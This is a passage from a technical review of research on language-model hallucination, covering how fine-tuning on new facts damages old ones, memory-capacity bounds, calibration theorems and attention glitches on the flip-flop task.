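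Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and warned that others might behave differently. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) have since reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the fine-tuning data contained only known facts.

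Kaplan and colleagues also repeated the experiment with some of the layers frozen. The table gives the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Layers trained | New facts | Known facts in the fine-tuning data | Known facts outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

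Training only the feed-forward layers did almost exactly as much damage as training the whole model, which agrees with the conclusion from the biographies. The model trained only in its attention layers learned almost none of the new facts, so its result can't show whether storing them there would have been harmless.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage spread to kinds of questions absent from the fine-tuning data. Training a model on answers it didn't already know to "Where is X located?" could make its answers to "Who founded Y?" less accurate. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer questions in general without support from stored knowledge. Two other explanations are that new facts use up limited storage, and that they interfere with stored facts about similar subjects.

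Kaplan and colleagues compared these explanations by teaching the 1.5-billion-parameter model to place invented locations in real countries. Some locations had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million new facts with realistic names lowered its accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while learning facts with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale. If a shortage of storage were the cause, both kinds should have been harmful.

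To test intermediate cases, they replaced one or two tokens of each invented name with random ones. They also measured how similar the model's internal vectors for the new names were to those for real cities before fine-tuning. With 10,000 new facts, forgetting increased with this similarity:

| Type of name | Cosine similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
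| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as a matrix W. Every subject x has a key vector k_x, and every answer y has a vector u_y. Storing a fact adds the product u_y k_xᵀ to W. The score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀWk_x, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

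Suppose the model now learns that Bergadena is in Greece. To a first approximation, one training step changes the score of answer y for Milan by

η · ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are inner products, which measure how far two vectors point the same way. The last factor is large because the two names have similar keys, so the step also raises the score of Greece for Milan. After enough such steps, Greece can score higher than Italy. With a random identifier, the push towards Greece is just as strong, but the identifier's key is less similar to Milan's, so the score of Greece for Milan rises less.

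This account predicts which names will do more harm, but not how much. By the same reasoning, the biographies should be a hard case, because the new people's names are made of the same parts as the old ones.

The experiment does not fully rule out a learned habit of guessing. A model could learn to guess only when a name looks realistic, and that habit would also spread more easily from names that resemble real ones. Interference between similar subjects also fits less easily with the damage Gekhman and colleagues found across different kinds of question.

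Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, mainly used a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They taught it biographies of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about known and unknown people. When every fact of one type in the fine-tuning data was unknown, such as everyone's university, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The drop was much smaller when the data included some known facts of that type.

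In these runs, the model's attention to people's names weakened as its accuracy fell, which seems to contradict the stable attention Zucchet and colleagues observed. But Dang and colleagues measured attention relative to a second model fine-tuned only on known facts, and such training strengthens attention to names. Part of the reported decline may therefore come from stronger attention in the second model rather than weaker attention in the first.

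Dang and colleagues also added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values. This reduced false answers, so changes in attention probably contribute to the damage in their model. But on real-world questions, accuracy improved even though attention to names fell further, so attention to names cannot be the whole explanation. Ending the fine-tuning with a small number of known facts improved both attention and accuracy.

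### Out-of-context reasoning

Fine-tuning can also lead a model to make claims that go beyond its training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on the facts that Alice lives in Paris, Alice speaks French and Raul lives in Paris might answer that Raul speaks French, which is a reasonable inference. If the second fact is instead that Alice codes in Java, the same step leads to the unfounded claim that Raul codes in Java. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that one mechanism produces both answers. They call it out-of-context reasoning because the model combines facts from separate training examples rather than from its prompt.

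One study fine-tuned five pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 invented people, divided into five groups of 20. Each group shared a pair of properties, such as a city and a language. The training data gave the first property for everyone but the second for only four people in each group. The study tested whether the models would extend the second property to the other 16.

The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is best. For real pairings of city and language, all five models scored between 0 and 0.13. The other pairings, such as a sport with a type of music or a city with the wrong language, had no causal basis. A model that had learned only that the answer was a type of music, and guessed among the five offered, would average 2. The 20 results for these arbitrary pairings ranged from 0.15 to 4.55, and 17 were better than 2. The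 models therefore usually learned the arbitrary links, though less reliably than the real ones. Huang and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the one with the best test score, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

Whether the arbitrary answers are hallucinations depends on the reference world. In the training data, everyone whose second property is given follows the pairing, and the test scores the answer that follows it as correct. The claim that Raul codes in Java is unfounded only because people know that the city someone lives in does not determine which programming language they use. Nothing in the training data distinguishes this link from the one between Paris and French, although pretraining may help a model tell them apart.

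To find out how the model extends a pairing, Huang and colleagues trained a much simpler transformer from scratch. It has a single attention layer with one head, no feed-forward layers and about 49,000 weights. Its input is a person, a relation and an end marker, and its output is the answer. The task had 80 people in 20 groups of four, and the training data gave the second property for only one person in each group.

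In an attention layer, a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O together determine what the layer outputs when it attends to a token. They can be merged into a single matrix, W = W_O·W_Vᵀ. Theorists often train W directly because it can express the same functions as the two separate matrices. Huang and colleagues trained both versions, and both fitted the training data perfectly. For people whose second property was not in the training data, the model with separate matrices also gave the right answer, while the model with the merged matrix did no better than guessing.

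The difference arises because, when many solutions fit the data, gradient descent favours a different one in each setup. With a merged matrix, training tends towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With separate matrices, it tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Singular values measure the strength of the independent patterns that make up a matrix, so minimising their sum favours low-rank matrices, which have few such patterns.

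A simplified example with two people shows the effect. The rows stand for Alice and Raul, the columns for Paris and Java, and x is the missing entry for Raul and Java:

| | Paris | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The squared Frobenius norm is 3 + x², which is smallest when x is 0, so the merged version does not link Raul to Java. The nuclear norm falls from about 2.24 when x is 0 to its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the version with separate matrices fills in Java for Raul. The two rows are then identical, and one pattern describes both people.

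Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for the full task, assuming the attention weights are fixed. They scale the scores so that the right answer to every training question scores at least 1 higher than each wrong one. For people whose second property is missing, the expected answer then leads by at least √(m_train/m_test) or 1, whichever is smaller, where m_train is the number of people in each group with both properties in the data and m_test is the number with only the first. With 4 and 16 people, as in the experiment on large models, the lead would be at least 0.5. A single person per group with both properties is enough to guarantee a positive lead, which may explain why the large models picked up arbitrary links from so few people. With a merged matrix, the lead over the other possible second properties is exactly 0.

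Ordinary transformers keep the two matrices separate, so the version that extends pairings is more realistic. But they also have many layers, feed-forward networks and attention weights that change during training, and the proof for separate matrices covers none of these.

Out-of-context reasoning also cannot explain the confident answers about strangers in the biographies. The program draws every attribute independently, so the model has no pairing to extend and no fact about a stranger to start from.

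## Do limited memory and rare facts force false answers?

According to two mathematical arguments, a language model must give some false answers, however good its training. The first is that when a calibrated model has to produce statements, it will invent some in place of the rare facts missing from its training data. The second is that a model without enough memory for all its facts will accept some falsehoods as true, even if it was trained on every fact and is allowed to decline to answer. Both arguments apply to any learning algorithm, and experiments on compact transformers show how closely actual training approaches these limits.

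### Facts missing from the training data

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider atomic facts that they call arbitrary, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. They treat the training data as n true statements drawn at random from a source, such as all posts about lunches. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement drawn from the source contains a fact that is not in the training data.

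A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the missing mass as the share of training statements whose fact occurs exactly once. If we remove one of the n statements at random, its fact is new to the other n − 1 only if it occurred once. This share is therefore the chance that the removed statement's fact is new to the rest, which is almost the same as the chance that the next statement's fact will be new.

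Calibration here applies to whole statements. The statements that a calibrated model generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the source. If a fifth of what the source produces is new, the model will also put roughly a fifth of its probability on statements outside its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false because each person ate only one of thousands of possible lunches, so nearly all of that fifth falls on false statements.

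With a probability of at least 99% over the possible training sets, the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The last two terms are small when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. The proof also assumes regularity, meaning that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data.

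This bound does not explain errors about facts that appear many times, about arithmetic, or about text in the model's prompt. The titles of published papers usually appear in many places, yet language models often invent titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be a separate cause.

The knowledge graph shows how much the regularity assumption matters. If the facts about withheld subjects had all been arbitrary, almost every answer about them would have been false, but Hron and colleagues' best models answered nearly half correctly. The models could not infer some facts, including track names and birth dates.

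The bound also applies to new statements from the source, not to questions about the training data. Every triple in the graph occurs once, but the best model gave false answers to only about 5% of questions about its training facts.

### From generating statements to classifying them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". It compares generating a valid statement with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. In the simpler task, half the statements are valid ones from the training source and half are errors picked at random.

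Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a statement valid if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors, err_class is its misclassification rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives the statements above the threshold and the total that the source gives them.

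The derivation is short. The two halves of the test have equal weight, so twice the misclassification rate is the sum of two quantities:

- The share of errors above the threshold. The model generates each of these with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so their share is at most the probability that it generates one of them.
- The source's total probability for valid statements below the threshold. This differs by at most δ from the model's total for everything below the threshold, which consists of the remaining errors and at most |V| valid statements with a probability of 1/|E| or less each.

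Adding the two gives err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the bound.

If a person's birthday is not in the training data, a calibrated model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It misclassifies only the true date, which gives a misclassification rate of 50%. Doubling this rate and subtracting 2/364 (the valid responses are the true date and "I don't know") leaves 99.5%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

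The same reduction applies to models that are unsuited to a task. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model cannot match "her mind" and "his mind" to the right sentence. It is wrong at least half the time on this pair, and more training data would not help.

### What a singleton rate of 20% predicts

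The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The full theorem subtracts several terms from the singleton rate sr:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

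N is the number of training examples. For a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error depends heavily on it:

| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None (the bound is negative) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The 20% figure is also close to the best a calibrated model can achieve. Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples.

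The theorem assumes that birthdays are random and independent, that the training data contains no errors, and that each answer can be written in only one way. It also assumes that people appear in test questions as often as they do in the training data. This matters because the singleton rate is the share of training examples, not of people, in which the person appears only once. Suppose 100 training examples consist of 20 about each of four celebrities and one about each of 20 other people. The singleton rate is 20%, although 83% of the people appear only once. The theorem would not cover a test that asked about all 24 people equally often.

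The bound does not explain the overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues found. Their default run contains about 32 biographies per person, so almost nobody appears only once and the singleton rate is close to zero. The held-out people could not appear in the training data, so the theorem does not cover questions about them.

### Can a model avoid the bound by giving up calibration?

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss should be close to calibrated. Later training can undo this. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

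Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration in Kalai and Vempala's framework with a simpler property. A model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Suppose there are at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, all equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so any that the model generates is almost certainly false. If the model puts 20% of its probability on unseen statements, there is a 95% chance that at least 19.6% of its total probability goes to false ones.

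Without an extra assumption about how often unseen facts occur, the earlier bound had an error term that grew with the training set, so it did not rule out that enough data would eliminate hallucination. The new bound has no such term, so a large training set does not help a model that still innovates. But when Das and Srivastava restate their result in terms of missing mass, they have to divide by the number of facts plus one. With 1,000 facts and a missing mass of 20%, the result guarantees only that a calibrated model hallucinates at least about 0.02% of the time.

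Their result also assumes that a model cannot distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, so it does not cover facts the model can infer from its training data. If a model trained on "A is the father of B" outputs "B is the child of A", that statement is new but not a hallucination.

Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of outputs that were not in the training data closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. The judges only decided whether a text could be a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual errors. It also did not test transformers.

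### Facts as members of a set

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) rule out missing data by studying a closed world, in which the model trains on every fact and every other claim counts as false. The model only has to recognise these facts, but there are very few of them compared with the number of plausible claims.

A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for the same task. It accepts every member of a set and wrongly accepts a small share ε of non-members. When members are a vanishing share of all possible items, any filter with this one-sided error needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per member. That is about 3.3 bits per fact if the filter may accept 10% of falsehoods, and about 6.6 bits if it may accept only 1%. Halving ε takes one more bit per fact.

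The length of a fact does not enter this formula. Writing out a random string of 15 letters takes about 70 bits, yet a filter can recognise it with 6.6 bits at a 1% error rate. Guo and Li describe a filter that does this. For an error rate of about 1%, it works as follows:

1. A fixed random function turns every claim into a list of numbers from 0 to 100. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101.
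2. The filter stores one list, y. For every fact, multiplying y by the fact's list entry by entry and adding up the products gives 0. With n facts this is n equations, which always have a non-zero solution if y has n + 1 entries.
3. To check a claim, the filter computes the same sum and accepts the claim if the result is 0.

A false claim is equally likely to give any of the 101 results, so about 1% of false claims pass the filter. The filter needs about one entry of y per fact, and each entry takes log₂ 101 (about 6.7) bits.

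A filter can save memory by also rejecting some facts. If it rejects a share f of them, the minimum number of bits per fact is

(1 − f) · log₂((1 − f)/ε) + f · log₂(f/(1 − ε))

With 3.3 bits of memory per fact, a model can accept every fact while accepting 10% of falsehoods. With the same memory, it can accept only 1% of falsehoods if it rejects about 36% of facts. If a model must accept no falsehoods, the memory it needs per fact grows without limit as the number of possible claims grows, unless it rejects every fact.

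A model that accepts only 1% of false claims can still give mostly false answers if false claims far outnumber true ones. If it receives equal numbers of each, it accepts about one false claim for every 100 true ones. If it receives 999 false claims for each true one, about 91% of the claims it accepts are false.

### Why the errors have high confidence

Guo and Li prove that a model with too little memory does not make the best use of it by forgetting some facts or by giving doubtful claims a middling probability. Their proof assumes that the model's score is its probability that a claim is true and that training penalises errors with the cross-entropy loss.

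The general form of their theorem compares two distributions, the model's scores for facts and its scores for falsehoods. The minimum memory per fact is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between them that the permitted loss allows. For the cross-entropy loss, the only optimal solution gives the same high score to every fact and to a share q of falsehoods, and 0 to all other falsehoods. This requires log₂(1/q) bits per fact. With 3.3 bits per fact, for example, the model might give a score of 0.9 to all the facts and to 10% of the falsehoods.

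The filter helps explain this result. A claim that fails the check must be false, so the model can safely give it a score of 0. The memory can't distinguish facts from falsehoods that happen to pass, so all claims that pass get the same score. Forgetting a fact would be harmful because the fact would look like any other rejected claim. Giving it a score of 0 would make the loss infinite, so the model would have to raise the score of every rejected claim.

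Therefore, no threshold on the scores of such an ideal model can remove the errors without also removing the facts. The scores of facts and errors may overlap less in a real model, in which case a threshold can help, but any resulting rule for accepting claims is still subject to the trade-off between forgotten facts and accepted falsehoods.

### Tests of the memory argument

Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers from scratch to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, or roughly 0.6, 1 or 2.2 per string. For each string, the model output a score between 0 and 1. Every training step used all the strings to be recognised (the true strings) and an equal number of new random ones, and they varied how heavily errors on true strings counted in the loss.

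In every setting, the models scored some random strings as high as true ones. The overlap was clearest when the scores for true strings were tightly concentrated. When errors on true strings had little weight, both groups of scores spread out. The theory does not predict this spread, which Guo and Li attribute to the architecture. Giving errors on true strings more weight made the models recognise more true strings but also accept many more false ones.

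In one run with equal weights, the trained model's scores carried 1.81 bits of information per string, about 12% more than the theoretical minimum of 1.61 for the same losses. By the formula above, even an ideal model at that minimum would give about a third of all random strings the same score as the true ones, so it would still make many confident errors.

There are 26¹⁵ possible strings of this length, but the appendix gives the share of true strings in the main runs as about 0.003, which would fit a total of only about five million possible strings. True strings are rare under either figure, and the results were similar when the share rose to 0.03. At 0.3, the gap to the theoretical minimum widened to 40–45%. All runs used the same random seed.

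The second test used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li froze its weights and trained only small added matrices, a method called LoRA. The rank of these matrices sets the number of trainable parameters, which was about 104,000 at rank 2 and about 209,000 at rank 4. The model had to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit identifiers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits.

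The model again gave high confidence to some false numbers as well as true ones. Across 12 runs, the scores carried 14–22% more information than the minimum, with no visible difference between random identifiers and real ISBNs. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not improve the trade-off it reached.

This extends the result to real identifiers, though ISBNs are nearly as arbitrary as random numbers once the prefix is fixed. The experimenters removed only their 10,000 chosen ISBNs from the false set, so that set may contain the numbers of other real books. Accepting one of these counts as an error in the experiment's closed world even though the book exists. Both tests also trained the models on labelled falsehoods, which ordinary pretraining does not include.

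### How much can a transformer store?

The memory argument matters in practice only if models are short of room for facts. Guo and Li measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter in models trained from scratch, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li had measured on biographies.

| Experiment | Parameters trained | Passes or exposures per fact | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, from scratch (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1M to 500M | 1,000 | About 2 |
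| Biographies, from scratch (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1M to 500M | 100 | About 1 |
| Random strings, from scratch (Guo and Li) | 8,767 to 33,085 | 30,000 | About 2 |
| Identifiers and ISBNs, LoRA (Guo and Li) | 208,896 | 80 | 0.17 |
| ISBNs, LoRA (Guo and Li) | 104,448 | 80 | 0.27 |

Guo and Li attribute the low LoRA figures to the added matrices, which can make only limited adjustments to a frozen model. The much shorter training may also have contributed. Training length may have affected the other figures too. Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies trained too briefly, so 2 bits per parameter may partly reflect the training method rather than a fixed ceiling.

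A model's memory for arbitrary facts may also be much smaller than its total capacity. Guo and Li argue that models use their memory first for grammar and other common patterns, because learning these reduces the loss more. They cite an experiment by Pan, Wang and Li with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times. But at 2 bits per parameter, that model would have room for over 1,200 bits per profile, so the low accuracy is more likely due to too few exposures than to a lack of space.

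Hron and colleagues studied the same question in larger models, with 3.15 million to 1.61 billion non-embedding parameters, trained from scratch on the knowledge graph. For a fixed set of facts, larger and longer-trained models gave fewer false answers about their training data. When model size and training length were fixed, training on 10% of the graph instead of 1% raised the rate of false answers. The extra data mainly added facts to memorise, whereas more text usually improves a language model.

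Even on the smaller sample, reducing false answers to 5% took at least 20 passes through the data and a model about ten times larger than standard scaling rules recommended for that much data.

The remaining errors need not come from a lack of storage. The smaller sample has about 6.5 million triples, so the largest model has about 250 parameters per triple. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 500 bits, more than a date or a song title normally takes. Random sampling causes much of the 5%, since most of these errors disappeared at a temperature of 0. Some of the rest may occur because training did not use the available space well. Lack of space is a more plausible cause in models with only a few million parameters, the smallest of which has about one parameter for every two triples.

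### Missing data and compression in one formula

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine the two causes of error in one bound. There are N questions, each with one of K equally likely answers. The model trains on M of them, stores at most B bits about the answers, and has to answer every question. Its error rate is then at least

(M/N) · D(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The first part is the error from compression. D(B/M) is the smallest possible error rate on the training questions when the model has B/M bits for each. It solves the equation

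log₂ K − h(D) − D · log₂(K − 1) = B/M

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). Once the model has log₂ K bits per question, D is 0. The second part is the error from missing data, since the model can only guess at questions it has not trained on.

With 10 possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.3 bits per question, so 160 bits are enough for about 48 questions. Wang and colleagues calculate what happens with 5,000 questions in total:

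| Training questions | Minimum error on training questions | Minimum error on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

Adding training questions makes recall of each one much worse, while the overall error rate falls slightly. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would miss the loss of recall. Storing a few answers perfectly and forgetting the rest again produces more errors than storing partial information about all of them. If the model stored 48 of the 500 answers perfectly and guessed the rest, it would get about 81% of the 500 wrong, compared with 65.3% if it stored partial information about every answer.

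Wang and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune four pretrained models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on random names paired with one of ten labels. As the number of names grew, errors on the training names rose towards the 90% expected from guessing. Raising the LoRA rank, which makes the trained matrices larger, delayed this rise in the 8-billion-parameter model, as expected if memory is limited. Errors on names outside the training data stayed near 90%. In the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, recall failed sooner for reworded questions than for the original wording, so part of the measured error may come from retrieval rather than storage. LoRA rank is also only a rough measure of memory, because it affects how training proceeds as well as how much the model can store.

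Wang and colleagues find that a model can cover far more questions with the same memory when the data has regularities, such as a known rule that lets it answer ten questions from one stored fact. Consistent with this, errors in their experiments rose later when several questions shared an underlying fact.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, emphasise the opposite effect. They divide the information a model takes from its data into rules, atomic facts, and a remainder that records which examples happened to be in the training set. If the total amount of information is fixed, more information about rules leaves less for facts. In their experiments on relations, adding facts that follow from others did not necessarily help models tell true atomic facts from false ones, and more complex rules could require larger models. Anxin Guo also co-wrote the membership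 argument, so the two papers are not independent.

The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues assume the rule is already known and takes up no memory, while Xu and colleagues count the memory needed to learn it. A simple rule that answers many questions should save memory overall, but a complex rule with few uses may take up more memory than it saves. Neither kind of rule helps with facts it does not imply.

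### Does abstention help?

A model can avoid the guaranteed error on rare facts by declining to answer. Suppose 80% of questions concern people in the training data, and the model answers these correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest. It makes no errors, but its responses have a total probability of 1 under the model and only 0.8 in the source, where the remaining questions have real answers. The miscalibration δ is therefore 0.2, which lowers the guaranteed error from 20% to zero. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a program that looks up answers in a database and declines to answer everything else.

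"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing after pretraining because of how developers evaluate them. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Of ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

Declining at the right time also takes memory, because the model has to distinguish people in its training data from everyone else. The formula from Wang and colleagues doesn't count this memory, because it treats the list of training questions as given. In their example with 500 training questions out of 5,000, an exact list would take about 2,340 bits, nearly 15 times the 160 bits available for answers. An approximate list would take fewer bits, but the model would then answer some questions it should have declined.

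A model cannot avoid the memory limit by abstaining. In Guo and Li's closed-world setting, declining a claim is the same as rejecting it, so a more cautious model accepts fewer falsehoods only by rejecting more facts. Xu and colleagues derive a limit that leads to the same conclusion. If a model accepts a share α of the facts and has R nats of information per fact, it accepts falsehoods at a rate of at least exp(−(R + h(α))/α), with h in nats. Changing the acceptance threshold changes α but not R. Looking facts up in an external database avoids the limit because the model no longer has to store them.

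Small models can have more than enough memory to abstain when they don't know the answer. In Zucchet and colleagues' biographies, recognising 64,000 people while mistaking 1% of strangers for them would take about 425,000 bits, and storing all 64,000 people's attributes would take about 3.8 million. At 2 bits per parameter, the study's model with 44 million non-embedding parameters could hold about 88 million bits, and a tenth of that would still be enough. A lack of memory therefore probably doesn't explain the model's confident answers about strangers. Its training data contained no questions to which "I don't know" was the right answer, so telling strangers from people it had trained on never reduced its loss.

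## Why do small models misreport what is in their context?

Missing data and limited memory can explain false answers about facts a model has to recall, but not false answers about something written in its prompt. The flip-flop task of Liu, Ash and colleagues isolates this kind of error by having the model track a single bit. Transformers trained on the task answer almost every question correctly, but most make occasional mistakes that a much smaller recurrent network avoids. Context errors can also arise when a word association learned in training competes with the answer in the prompt.

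### The flip-flop language

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. In the flip-flop language, each read (r) must return the bit from the latest write (w), whatever bits follow the ignores (i) in between. The string "w 1 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 i 1 r 0" works as follows:

| Tokens | Stored bit afterwards | How the bit is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| w 1 | 1 | At random |
| i 0 | 1 | At random |
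| r 1 | 1 | Must match the stored bit |
| w 0 | 0 | At random |
| i 1 | 0 | At random |
| i 1 | 0 | At random |
| r 0 | 0 | Must match the stored bit |

At the last read, the model has to output 0, although the nearest bit and most of the earlier bits are 1. In the main experiments, the models trained only on the bits that follow a read, since the others are unpredictable or irrelevant. Models that trained on every token failed in similar ways.

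Each string has 512 tokens, or 256 instructions. The first instruction is always a write and the last is always a read. The program draws the others independently, with writes and reads equally likely, so the share of ignore instructions determines how far back the model has to look. Liu and colleagues trained their models on strings with 80% ignores and tested them on three kinds of string:

| Test strings | Ignore | Write | Average distance to the last write | Reads tested |
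|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 10% | About 10 instructions | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 1% | About 100 instructions, before the cut-off | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 45% | About 2 instructions | 345,781 |

The average distance is 1 divided by the write probability if the string is long enough. In sparse strings, the write at the start limits the distance, which lowers the average to about 92 for the final read.

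Sparse and dense strings can occur in the training data, but very rarely. A standard training run has 160,000 strings, with about 4.2 million reads in total. Given the probabilities above, only about 70 of those reads should come more than 100 instructions after the last write. In the sparse test, about a quarter of reads do.

### Rare errors in trained transformers

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in total. They trained their six-layer baseline, which has 19 million parameters, from scratch with 500 different random seeds. They also tried 64 combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads, along with many other training choices.

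Apart from a few that had not finished learning, the models made no errors on ordinary strings. But they made occasional errors, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches, on both sparse and dense strings. The error rate varied widely between random seeds, and even between checkpoints of the same run while accuracy on ordinary strings stayed the same. Changing either the initial weights or the order of the training data was enough to change the result.

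Testing only ordinary strings would therefore have missed the problem. Even for those strings, 26,508 correct answers in a row cannot rule out an error rate of about 0.01%. At that rate, roughly one in ten computations with 1,000 such steps would contain an error.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, with 133,000 parameters. After 500 training steps instead of 10,000, it made no errors on the sparse or dense strings in any of 100 runs. An LSTM processes tokens one at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. It can overwrite the summary at a write instruction and leave it unchanged at an ignore instruction, so it never has to search through earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues caution that recurrent networks may still fail over much longer distances.

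### How attention can fail

The transformers' errors do not come from an inability to represent the solution. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers with one attention head each are enough for strings up to a given length T. The first layer marks each write and the bit after it. The second layer gives every position j the score

c · (m_j + j/T)

where m_j is 1 for marked positions and 0 for others, and c is a large constant. Marked positions score higher than unmarked ones, and later positions score higher than earlier ones, so the bit of the latest write gets the highest score. Training does not have to find this solution, however. In the six-layer models that Liu and colleagues examined, attention was spread over many positions and was hard to interpret.

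A limit on how far back the models can look in the string cannot fully explain their errors. A model that could look back only 50 instructions would have to guess on many reads in sparse strings, but the trained models answered most of these correctly. It would also make practically no errors on dense strings, where the chance of going 50 instructions without a write is about one in 10 trillion, yet the trained models did make errors there.

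Another possible cause is diluted attention. An attention layer converts its scores into weights that add up to 1. If every score lies between −s and s, the largest weight that one of T positions can receive is

e^(2s) / (e^(2s) + T − 1)

If attention scores are limited to the range −3 to 3, one position can get at most 89% of the attention among 50 positions, 44% among 512, and about 7% among 5,000. A layer with bounded scores therefore cannot keep its attention on a single write as the input grows.

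Dilution alone does not explain the test results, because the sparse and dense strings are no longer than the training strings. Dilution is also harmless if the layer discards whatever it takes from ignored positions. Only the number of writes then matters, and there are about 26 in an ordinary string and 115 in a dense one. Liu and colleagues therefore consider dilution a possible cause of errors on dense strings. It is a less natural explanation for errors on sparse strings, which average only three or four writes.

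Attention can also be sharp but focused on the wrong position. Liu and colleagues analyse a one-layer model that represents position as a number that grows steadily along the string. When the model is at position i, the score of an earlier position j includes a term a · i · j, where a depends on the weights. If a is positive, this term raises the scores of recent tokens more, and in a long enough string it outweighs the score difference between writes and ignores. If a is negative, the model eventually attends more to an old write than to the latest one. The model can be right at every length only if a is exactly 0.

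For example, suppose the only write is at position 1, a is 0.0001, and without the extra term the write would score 10 points higher than any other token. At position 100, the extra term raises the latest token's score by about 1 point relative to the write's, so the model still attends to the write. From position 317 onwards, it raises it by more than 10 points, so the model attends to the latest token instead.

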